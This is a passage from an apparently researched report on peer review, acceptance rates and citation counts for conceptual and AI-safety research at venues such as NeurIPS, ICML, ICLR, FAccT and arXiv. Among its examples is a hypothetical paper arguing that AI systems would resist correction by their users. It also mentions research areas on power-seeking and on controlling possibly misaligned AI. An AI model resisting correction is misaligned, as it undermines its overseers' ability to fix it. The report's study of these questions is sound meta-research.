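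The high bar makes modest conceptual work hard to place. Suppose one paper improves an existing method for detecting deceptive answers by a few percentage points, and another removes an ambiguity from a widely used definition of deception. The first can enter as General, where reviewers ask whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. The second has no theorem, so it can't enter as Theory, and it is unlikely to transform the field, as Concept & Feasibility requires. It would have to enter as General and rely on reviewers accepting careful argument as support. They might, since the General guidelines reward work that deepens understanding and mention theory and experiments only as examples of support.

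Negative Results could suit proofs that some safety method cannot work. NeurIPS gives the example of *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017), which proved, without depending on experiments, that a risk score cannot in general satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. A negative result need not include a solution, but it must surprise readers. The guidelines illustrate this with the fact that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight boundary, cannot separate groups divided by a curved one. A paper proving this could be clear and very important, but it would fail on originality because readers already know the result or would not be surprised by it.

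### Where an argument or an interview study would fit

A philosophical paper might argue, without a theorem or an experiment, that AI systems trained in a certain way would probably resist correction by their users. It could enter the main track as General or as Concept & Feasibility, with the difficulties already described, but the examples suggest that the organisers would send it to the separate track for position papers. One example paper claims that probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference. The organisers place it in the position track because its main contribution is "a conceptual stance" and not a concrete algorithm.

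At ICML, a position paper argues for what should be done. ICML asks reviewers to check that it identifies plausible steps and who should take them. The paper on correction would therefore need to add a recommendation, perhaps that developers test for such resistance before release. NeurIPS seems to allow more. The positions it invited for 2026 include "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" (NeurIPS, 2026), which is a claim about what is happening and recommends nothing.

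ICML also requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable". Falsifiability suits forecasts, such as a claim that a safety method will stop working on more capable systems, better than it suits definitions or moral claims. No observation would refute the statement that developers ought to weigh the interests of future generations. Reviewers could reject much of moral philosophy if they read "falsifiable" strictly, or accept it if they take the word to mean "open to serious objection". The Alignment Journal's request for arguments "precise enough to be wrong" is easier to read in this looser sense.

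Suppose researchers interview 30 engineers about how they decide that a model is safe to release. Reviewers of General papers can give credit for "unique data", which the study has, but none of the five descriptions mentions interviews or how to judge them. Use-Inspired papers often involve work with experts in a field, but reviewers expect them to offer insights that guide the development of methods. The separate track for evaluations and datasets might suit the study if it concentrated on how companies evaluate models.

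The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a more obvious venue for such a study. Two of the six focus areas at FAccT (2026), "experiences and interactions" and "power and practice", accounted for 118 of its 325 accepted papers. The chairs recruited reviewers from all six areas and let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings if their discipline requires publication elsewhere. A philosopher who needs a journal article for promotion could use that option. But fairness and accountability are only part of what safety researchers study, and a FAccT reviewer may know little about misalignment.

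### What happened to position papers

ICML had a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS opened its own in 2025. On both tracks, papers that argue a position do not compete directly with papers that present methods. None of ICML's eight review criteria requires a new result. Reviewers consider the position, its support, its significance, its potential for discussion, its treatment of opposing views, its call to action, the writing and the use of the literature. They should disregard whether they agree with the position. Every paper must include a section on credible alternative views in the main text.

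NeurIPS's pilot position paper track was more selective than its main track in 2025. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), two of the pilot's organisers, report in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that it received 657 submissions and that the organisers desk-rejected 140 of them, or 21%. After withdrawals and a few reinstatements by the chairs, 496 remained for full consideration, and 40 of these were accepted, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

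The chairs of the position track chose a low number on purpose, so this gap doesn't by itself show a penalty for argument. They planned to give each accepted author new presentation formats and help communicating the message, which they could do for only a few people. They told rejected authors with high scores that they were "in good company", and recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept more. The main track had no comparable limit in practice. Its chairs accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold, and said that space had played a negligible role.

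NeurIPS reported that many people in the community perceived a bias against technical topics in the 2025 position track. The chairs attributed part of the imbalance to submissions that belonged in the main track, and conceded that the reviewers' expertise may have been skewed. Engelhardt and Gorman had desk-rejected papers that urged the community to adopt the authors' own method and offered benchmark results as evidence.

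Specialised conceptual work may still have been at a disadvantage. The organisers gave priority to positions that were "easily accessible" and desk-rejected papers whose arguments they struggled to understand. After review, they rejected some papers of high technical merit because the expertise required might have limited discussion. An argument for regulating AI companies would meet these criteria more easily than an argument about how an idealised agent should reason about copies of itself. There are no published figures on how many papers of either kind were submitted, so the criteria's effect on safety research is unknown.

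The chairs changed several of these practices for 2026. They aimed for acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks and drew reviewers from a shared pool. Reviewers were to put more weight on how well authors argued a position and less on how much discussion it might provoke. Authors had to support their positions with evidence, explain why the topic mattered now, and state why the paper belonged in the position track. They could also discuss the paper with reviewers again, a step the pilot had replaced with a survey. About 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive in 2025, so the chairs joined a scheme that withholds reviews from authors who fail to deliver their own.

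These changes should help careful arguments on unfashionable subjects, but the results needed to test that are not yet available. NeurIPS scheduled decisions for the main track and the evaluations and datasets track for 24 September 2026, and the position track planned to follow nearly the same dates. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) reports that organisers chose 19 of 62 tutorial proposals and that 88 journal papers will be presented, but it gives no acceptance rates for the position track or for any of the five contribution types. Nobody outside the organising committee can therefore tell whether the high bar for Concept & Feasibility led to a low acceptance rate.

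ICML's position track is no easier to assess. ICML (2026) lists the accepted position papers, and *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), from the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists those from the year before, but an acceptance rate can't be calculated without the number of submissions. *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, gives both numbers for the main track, where reviewers accepted 3,260 of 12,107 papers (26.9%).

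The lists do show that arguments about safety can be accepted. ICML chose *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* for a talk in 2025, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) lists *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* in its programme for that year's ICML. Both titles make a recommendation, as ICML's rules require.

### AI-written submissions

Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to the NeurIPS position track rose from 657 to about 970. The chairs had required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced in June that the track would desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking this rule. For another 123 (12.7%), authors had until 15 June to prove that they had done the substantive work.

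The chairs argue that an author who submits generated text leaves the work of verifying it to the reviewers, who cannot tell which ideas a person has thought through. Even if an author used AI responsibly and checked every line, the reviewers would have only that author's word for it. The chairs thought AI-written prose had especially little to offer in argumentative work, and they noted that the main track had a different policy.

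To find the papers, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into short passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated writing. A paper's score is the share of its passages that the detector flags. At first, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. Because the detector's standard passages run to 250 words or more, a little generated text could have caused it to flag a long passage of mostly human writing, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words.

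They then set their thresholds according to the other evidence. They rejected 77 papers on a score of at least 90% alone. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had other evidence against their authors, such as several solo submissions or another desk-rejected paper. The last 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without any such evidence, and their authors could appeal.

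Earlier audits had put the detector's false alarm rate below 0.1%. The chairs also ran it on 159 papers that FAccT accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and none scored as high as 50%. Their test of different kinds of AI assistance used only ten passages. It gives some assurance that the detector does not flag ordinary copy-editing, but it cannot rule out a few mistaken rejections.

Position papers had a much higher rate of apparent AI writing than other work. With the standard passages, 42.7% of position papers scored at least 90%, compared with 9.3% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track in the same year. The figure for the 2025 position track was 11.9%. A language model can produce a complete position paper from a one-sentence prompt, whereas an experimental paper also needs results, real or invented.

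This affects honest authors as well. In the invented example, where reviewers judge papers correctly 60% of the time and 20% of papers are valuable, a favourable review raises the probability that a paper is valuable to 27%. If a flood of generated papers cut the valuable share to 10%, the probability after a favourable review would be only 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36) = 14%. Authors who argue carefully therefore benefit from a filter that removes careless papers. The detector is an imperfect filter because it estimates who wrote the text rather than whether the argument is sound.

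### Posting an argument before review

The same concern led arXiv, the public archive where most machine-learning researchers post preprints, to announce a new rule in October 2025. Computer science position papers and review articles (surveys of existing research) must now be accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media reported that authors must document successful peer review, and that arXiv will probably reject papers without this documentation. Other subject areas may adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in AI-written papers.

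arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and the archive lacks the resources to check quality in depth. It said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. That count covers review articles only, and the press accounts give no figure for position papers. According to The Decoder, arXiv did not regard the requirement as a new rule, because neither type had ever been on its official list of accepted content. Moderators had let such papers in at their discretion when they were rare and usually good.

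Researchers can still post a new benchmark result to arXiv immediately, collect comments and citations, and submit it to a conference later, but they now have to wait for a position paper to be accepted before posting it. On the 2026 calendars, a position paper submitted to NeurIPS in May and rejected in late September could go to ICML in January, with a decision at the end of April, almost a year after it was finished. A second rejection would still keep it off arXiv. NeurIPS had turned down 456 position papers at the beginning of that same October, some with high scores, and any not yet on arXiv now lacked the documentation arXiv required.

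Authors without an acceptance can still publish on a personal website or a site such as the Alignment Forum, but most machine-learning researchers do not look for papers there. The requirement therefore gives authors outside universities, who often skip conferences, one more reason to stay on the forums. It also encourages authors to add a theorem or a small experiment to an argument so that moderators will treat it as ordinary research, a shift in effort of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

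arXiv's practice does not affect regular research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, so an interview study with its own data should pass. Some early reports made the practice sound broader, and 404 Media corrected its first version, which had given the impression that arXiv was turning away all computer-science papers still under review. Much depends on how a moderator classifies a paper. A paper that proposes a new definition and works out its consequences could count as research, while one with mostly the same text that urges developers to adopt the definition could count as a position paper. The rule does not distinguish between safety and capability research, so it would affect safety research more only if a larger share of safety papers consists of argument.

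### Denominators and subject areas

Acceptance rates look simple, but the answer depends on which papers one counts as having been in the running. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR (2026) reports that organisers desk-rejected 779 papers, that authors withdrew 5,042, and that 13,763 received a decision. (These three numbers add up to 59 more than the total, and the organisers do not explain the difference.) They accepted 5,355. The rate is

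5,355 ÷ 19,525 = 27.4% of valid submissions

5,355 ÷ 13,763 = 38.9% of papers that received a decision

ICLR quotes the lower figure. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* has slightly different counts, which give 27.0% and 38.7%, so the choice of denominator affects the rate far more than the choice of source. The denominator also changes the acceptance rate for the NeurIPS position track. The 40 accepted papers are 8.1% of the 496 that the chairs fully considered and 6.1% of the 657 submitted.

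The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison of acceptance rates between two kinds of work. Authors often withdraw a paper after seeing poor reviews, and some groups may do so more readily than others. In this invented case, authors submit 100 papers of each kind.

| | Conceptual | Benchmark-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Withdrawn after reviews | 40 | 20 |
| Decided | 60 | 80 |
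| Accepted | 24 | 28 |
| Accepted, as a share of submissions | 24% | 28% |
| Accepted, as a share of decisions | 40% | 35% |

Conceptual papers do worse by one measure and better by the other. The share of submissions accepted is usually the better guide to differences in success, because a paper withdrawn after harsh reviews has in effect been rejected. Some authors withdraw for unrelated reasons, such as finding an error, and a fair comparison would separate these cases where the records allow it.

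Comparing acceptance rates for safety research and other work requires rates by subject. ICLR asks authors to choose a primary area, and one option covers alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. Neither the organisers' retrospective nor Paper Copilot's overview breaks down acceptances by area. Outsiders could calculate the rates, because ICLR publishes reviews and decisions even for rejected papers. But the results would be hard to interpret, because the area combines work on preventing catastrophe with work on data privacy and biased predictions, and it includes both experiments and arguments. A low rate might reflect any of these, and a rate equal to the conference average could result from a low rate for conceptual papers and a high one for benchmarks. To separate them, someone would have to read or classify the individual submissions.

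The 2026 data have another flaw. During the discussion period, an outsider exposed the identities of many ICLR authors and reviewers, and some reviewers came under pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored the earlier scores and assigned new area chairs, who had to guess how the discussions would have ended. The organisers found that the overall relation between scores and acceptance was similar to previous years, but did not report whether this held within each subject area.

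FAccT publishes the number of accepted papers in each area. Of its 325 papers, 115 were mainly about evaluations and 30 were mainly about normative foundations and implications, the area closest to philosophy. Normative work therefore made up only 9% of the programme, even though the conference welcomes many disciplines. The chairs did not publish submissions by area, so the reason for this low share is unknown. The acceptance rate for normative papers would have been 50% if 60 had been submitted and 20% if 150 had been, compared with 33% for the conference overall.

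FAccT's figures also show how much a rule can change the acceptance rate. In 2026 its chairs for the first time let authors revise a promising paper and send it back to the same reviewers. They accepted 109 papers in the first round and invited revisions of 304, and later accepted 216 of those. Two-thirds of the accepted papers therefore came through a second round that most machine-learning conferences do not offer. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, which may be long enough to fix a gap in an argument but is often too short for new interviews or a large experiment.

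## Counts of published papers and citations

Conferences list the papers they accept, so researchers can count how many concern safety and what methods those papers use. Databases also record how often later papers cite each one. These counts can show whether safety papers make up a smaller share of accepted papers than capability papers do, but not whether they are accepted at a lower rate, because the counts leave out rejected papers.

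### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva gathered the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three, including FAccT, cover AI ethics. Of the 69,290 papers with a usable abstract, 2.5% came from the ethics conferences.

A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. The ethics class covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. A third class covered the reliability of narrower systems, and the fourth, general machine learning, covered everything else. The model put borderline papers in safety or ethics, and a second, more detailed pass removed papers that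 treated these topics as a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a separate count on LessWrong, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and shows a similar rise, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In both counts, a language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts, but labelling errors could hardly produce a more than tenfold increase. Reviewers clearly accept many safety papers, but they may still accept them less readily than other papers, because safety submissions could have grown even faster.

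The methods are much less varied than in ethics research. A paper can have several labels, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
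| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 37 papers (1.7%) are on agent foundations, 21 on policy and governance, 6 on strategy and forecasting, and 1 on AI welfare (the study of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect). Together these four topics make up 3.0% of the safety papers. Of the ethics papers, 313 (7.4%) are on normative and philosophical foundations.

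Part of this difference may come from where authors can publish. Silva's sample includes three ethics conferences but none devoted to safety. About 34% of the ethics papers appeared at those three conferences, compared with 3% of the safety papers. Without a venue like FAccT, which accepts papers on fairness, a philosopher writing about misalignment mostly had to persuade machine-learning reviewers or publish outside the sample.

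These topics also don't reliably indicate a paper's method. An agent foundations paper may consist of theorems, and a conceptual paper about supervising advanced AI would count under scalable oversight, which has 113 papers. The share of papers with automated metrics gives a rough upper limit on how many relied on argument alone. If 93.8% of safety papers use these metrics, about 135 papers from the six years do not, and some of those must be interview studies or mathematical proofs. However, a proposal with a small experiment, such as *AI safety via debate*, would count among the 93.8%. Silva's coding scheme has a label for papers supported only by argument, but the paper doesn't report how many received it.

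Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because its output stayed roughly level, at about 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025, while the rest of safety research grew about 45-fold. The ten conferences as a whole nearly tripled in size over the same period, so agent foundations also fell as a share of all accepted papers, from about 0.09% to 0.04%.

### How far to trust the labels

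To check the labels, Silva ran a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first pass. In the second pass they had to decide whether safety or ethics was a central aim of the paper, and they agreed 85% of the time. Most candidates pass this test, so the models would often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

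Silva reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, since (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. The models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided categories, is higher, at 0.79. One of the study's authors examined 34 disagreements on this question and agreed with the original model in 29.

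The published agreement figures do not cover the labels for method and evidence, so nobody has checked the 93.8% in this way. Small categories are especially sensitive to labelling errors. If the model mislabelled one in 200 of the other safety papers as agent foundations, 11 of the 37 papers in that category would be there by mistake.

Silva's sample also excludes workshops, journals and preprints, where some conceptual work appears, and the 40 papers in the NeurIPS position track. But it excludes the tracks for datasets and benchmarks too, so it omits some of the most benchmark-driven research. The sample may include some ICML position papers, because its 3,330 ICML papers for 2025 exceed Paper Copilot's main-track count by 70.

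The study's stated thesis is that AI cannot be safe while researchers leave anti-Black racism unaddressed. Silva specified in advance which results would contradict it, and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, which puts most research on social bias in the ethics class, so the study also uses measures that do not depend on a paper's class. The thesis does not concern agent foundations or philosophy, which makes a slant in those counts less likely. But it did shape the coding scheme, and the published results mainly contrast evidence from models with evidence from people, so readers have to infer the contrast between measurement and argument.

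Silva coded methods only for safety and ethics papers, so the data can't show whether safety papers rely on automated metrics more than capability papers do. The comparison with ethics, where 68.5% of papers use such metrics, shows only that papers without them can get into some conferences.

### Thirty-seven acceptances

The lack of data on submissions is the most serious limit, because 37 accepted papers on agent foundations fit almost any success rate.

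| Papers submitted, 2020–2025 (invented) | Papers accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 37 | 50% |
| 148 | 37 | 25% |
| 740 | 37 | 5% |

Large machine-learning conferences typically accept about a quarter of submissions. The acceptance rate for agent foundations would match that if researchers had submitted 148 papers, or about 25 a year. It would be twice as high with 74 submissions (about 12 a year). With 740 (about 123 a year), it would be a fifth of the typical rate, and researchers would have good reason to complain.

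The field plausibly submitted few papers, because it is small and its authors often avoid conferences. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of this research, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. But researchers elsewhere may have submitted papers repeatedly without success. The same reasoning applies to the 313 philosophical papers in ethics, so their greater number doesn't prove that reviewers there are kinder to philosophy.

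### Two communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched twelve conferences using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that matched both sets of keywords.

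Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly than Silva does. When Silva compared the two classifications, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety fell into the narrower safety class, while 31% fell under reliability research, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The share of safety research that counts as conceptual therefore depends on the definition used. The broader definition includes work on robustness and uncertainty, much of it experimental, so it would probably make the conceptual share even smaller.

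Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties among AI safety and ethics authors were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. Both are lower than the overall figure because a tie between the communities counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for each community. The three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If authors were paired at random in the same proportions, only about 51 of every 100 ties would be within one community.

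This separation could matter for conceptual safety research. Many of the people who have written and reviewed philosophical papers for AI conferences work in ethics, and safety researchers seldom write with them. However, co-authorship is only indirect evidence about review, since an area chair can assign a paper to a reviewer who doesn't know the authors. The network also leaves out the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the set, and these may include some philosophers who wrote for an AI conference only once.

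### What influential papers emphasise

*Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane's 2021 doctoral thesis, provides earlier evidence about the field's preferences. Birhane and several colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded which qualities the authors presented as merits of their work. They also published the study at FAccT in 2022. The thesis lists 67 such values. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work and generalisation (whether a method works on new data). Efficiency came fourth and novelty sixth.

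A conceptual safety paper can build on past work and be novel, but it usually has no performance or efficiency gains to report. If reviewers look for the merits that successful authors emphasize, such a paper has fewer of them. However, Birhane examined what authors wrote, not reviewers' decisions, and sampled only successful papers. If performance is emphasized just as often in obscure papers, then that emphasis is common across machine-learning research and does not explain who succeeds. The sample also predates most of the growth in safety research.

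### Research published by companies

Much safety research comes from AI companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The search included company websites as well as a preprint archive, so the count includes papers that never went to a conference.

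| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 0 |
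| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The table is now dated, but it shows how a topic can have few papers even when no reviewer has rejected any. Delaney and colleagues assessed how much each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more helpful. The researchers expected safety by design, deliberately misaligned models, and the safety of interacting systems to remain neglected without outside support.

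These categories are defined by subject, so conceptual work is scattered among them. Debate, for instance, counts as a way to improve human feedback. The collection also excludes research that companies kept private or published in a form other than a paper, so the counts understate what their researchers do. Companies may have good reasons for secrecy, such as not helping attackers.

### How often researchers cite safety papers

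On average, safety papers receive more citations than other AI papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the average safety article had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In an earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, the figures were 33 and 16.

*How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no widely accepted definition of safety research, so the observatory had to write its own. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, that definition goes beyond existential risk. The average therefore includes many papers that have little to do with catastrophic harm.

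An average can also be far higher than the citation count of a typical paper. If one paper in 100 has 1,900 citations and the other 99 have 9 each, the average is almost 28. A few famous papers on training methods could raise the average for safety research while most conceptual papers get very few citations. The observatory's comparison does not separate papers by method.

The field's youth, by contrast, lowers its citation counts, because papers need time to collect citations and 85% of the safety papers in Silva's sample appeared in 2024 or 2025. A fair comparison would match papers by publication year. The fall from 33 to 28 citations could simply reflect an influx of recent papers, though the observatory's sample may also have changed in other ways.

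Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of six leading US universities, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study compared five AI companies with the six universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided credit in proportion to authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations.

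Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic had 62 papers after this adjustment, averaging 131 citations each, while Stanford had 828, averaging 24. Strauss and colleagues found that, even after controlling for topic, a company paper was several times as likely as a university paper to be among the most cited 1%.

The companies' lead in safety research came mostly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation. They did little work on policy and governance. Aiming at safety therefore does not hinder a paper from being cited, at least when the paper reports experimental work by a famous company. The results provide little evidence about whether a conceptual safety paper would do as well.

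Gaps in the data affect the comparison. OpenAlex, the main database Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they took those from the company's website. The data also omit OpenAI's most influential alignment paper, which has about 13,000 citations, so the study understates OpenAI's lead. The researchers selected papers from the database by searching for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", but counted nearly all research posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. The study would therefore count a company paper about idealised agents but miss a university paper on the same subject if neither mentioned language models.

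### Funding and connections

Company papers may attract citations because they are better, because the company is famous, or because other researchers use its tools. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to study funding instead of employment. These papers cover all of AI, and most are not about safety.

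| Funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians are the most useful figures here. The paper also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, a measure that favours small groups. If every paper has 50 citations, a group of 100 papers and a group of 1,000 both have an h-index of 50, which is 50% of the first group but only 5% of the second.

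Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. By the usual calculation, which squares the correlation, funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation (0.133² = 0.018), not the 13.3% they state. Funding is therefore a poor predictor of a single paper's citations, even though the typical papers in the three groups differ widely. Companies may also fund teams that were already successful, and they produce software and datasets that thousands of later papers cite.

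This pattern could put some conceptual researchers at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their method. An independent researcher without a grant is in the group with a median of 10 citations, whether the paper contains an argument or a benchmark. Anyone who compared conceptual papers by independents with benchmark papers by company teams would mistake the effect of money and reputation for an effect of method.

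Personal connections matter as well. *Beyond Content* (Jie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to see whether researchers at the centre of the co-authorship network receive more citations. One of its measures, closeness, is the number of other researchers in the network divided by the sum of the steps needed to reach each of them. In a network of five people, someone who has written with all four others has a closeness of 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1, while someone at the end of a chain of five has 4 ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.4.

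Authors who were central in the network received more citations, and measures of their long-term position predicted this better than their recent connections did. To separate connections from content, Jie and colleagues first predicted each paper's citation rank from its text and then added the authors' positions, which reduced the prediction error by 2.4% to 4.8%. This modest effect may include some difference in quality that the text-based prediction missed. Because the network consists of published papers, someone who has written only forum posts has no position in it.

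### Philosophy and machine learning

Raw citation counts cannot show whether a philosophy paper has done better than a machine-learning paper, because the two fields have different citation habits. Suppose a field publishes the same number of papers every year, and each cites 10 earlier papers in the field. Each paper will eventually receive 10 citations on average. If each paper cites 40 instead, the average rises to 40, even though the work is no better. Papers in a growing field also receive more citations on average, because many new papers divide their citations among fewer old ones.

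The standard remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field, ideally among papers of the same age:

normalised score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations in its field

Jie and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Radicchi and colleagues, which found that citation patterns in different fields look nearly the same once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field. If the average philosophy paper receives 4 citations and the average machine-learning paper 40, a philosophy paper with 12 citations scores 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and a machine-learning paper with 60 scores 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The philosophy paper therefore scores twice as high with a fifth of the citations.

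Citation counts for conceptual safety research are hard to normalise because the research belongs to more than one field. The next table compares a paper with 20 citations to the invented average for philosophy and the observatory's averages for AI and for safety.

| Comparison field | Average citations | Score of a paper with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 4 | 5.0 |
| AI in general | 16 | 1.25 |
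| AI safety | 28 | 0.71 |

The same paper can look outstanding, slightly above average or below average, depending on the field it is compared with. A philosophy department and a machine-learning department could therefore judge its author quite differently, even if both calculate correctly. Comparing conceptual safety papers with benchmark-driven ones of the same age would avoid part of the problem, but the two groups may still have readers in fields of different sizes.

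Averages from different databases are also hard to compare. In the observatory's *AI safety* tables, articles with an author at Carnegie Mellon University average 90.3 citations for 2019 to 2024. Strauss and colleagues give an average of 19 for the same university's papers on generative AI. The two figures differ in subject, period and counting method, so the gap does not mean that safety papers there are cited almost five times as often as other work.

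### Missing forum posts

Citation databases mostly collect journal articles, conference papers and preprints, along with their reference lists. A post on the Alignment Forum normally has no entry of its own, so its author may have no recorded citations even if 30 later posts and 5 conference papers discuss it. A post that praises a conference paper also adds nothing to that paper's citation count.

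In their early survey of the field, Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and warned that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. A database search therefore undercounts conceptual work, though by how much depends on which posts count as research. Juric and colleagues also thought that publishing this way made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

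Strauss and colleagues faced a similar gap with Anthropic's papers, so they collected them from the company's website and looked up citations in Google Scholar. Someone could do the same for the Alignment Forum, but would first have to decide which posts resemble papers and which are closer to conversation. Readers' votes could not replace citations, because a vote takes a second and does not show that anyone used the idea. Until someone collects these data, a hiring committee that looks up a forum author in a standard database may find an empty record, even if other safety researchers have discussed the work widely.

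## Experiments and statistical studies on reviewers and grant panels

A paper missing from a conference programme may have been weak, or its reviewers may have misjudged it. Researchers can investigate this by giving the same paper to two groups of reviewers, or by assigning reviewers to proposals at random. They can also analyse complete sets of grant applications, including the unsuccessful ones that publication counts leave out.

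### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice asked separate committees to judge the same papers. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with committees that did not know anyone else was judging the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on this second experiment.

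| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.)

If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. At the average 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than this, but their results were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is uncertain because few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to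 62%.

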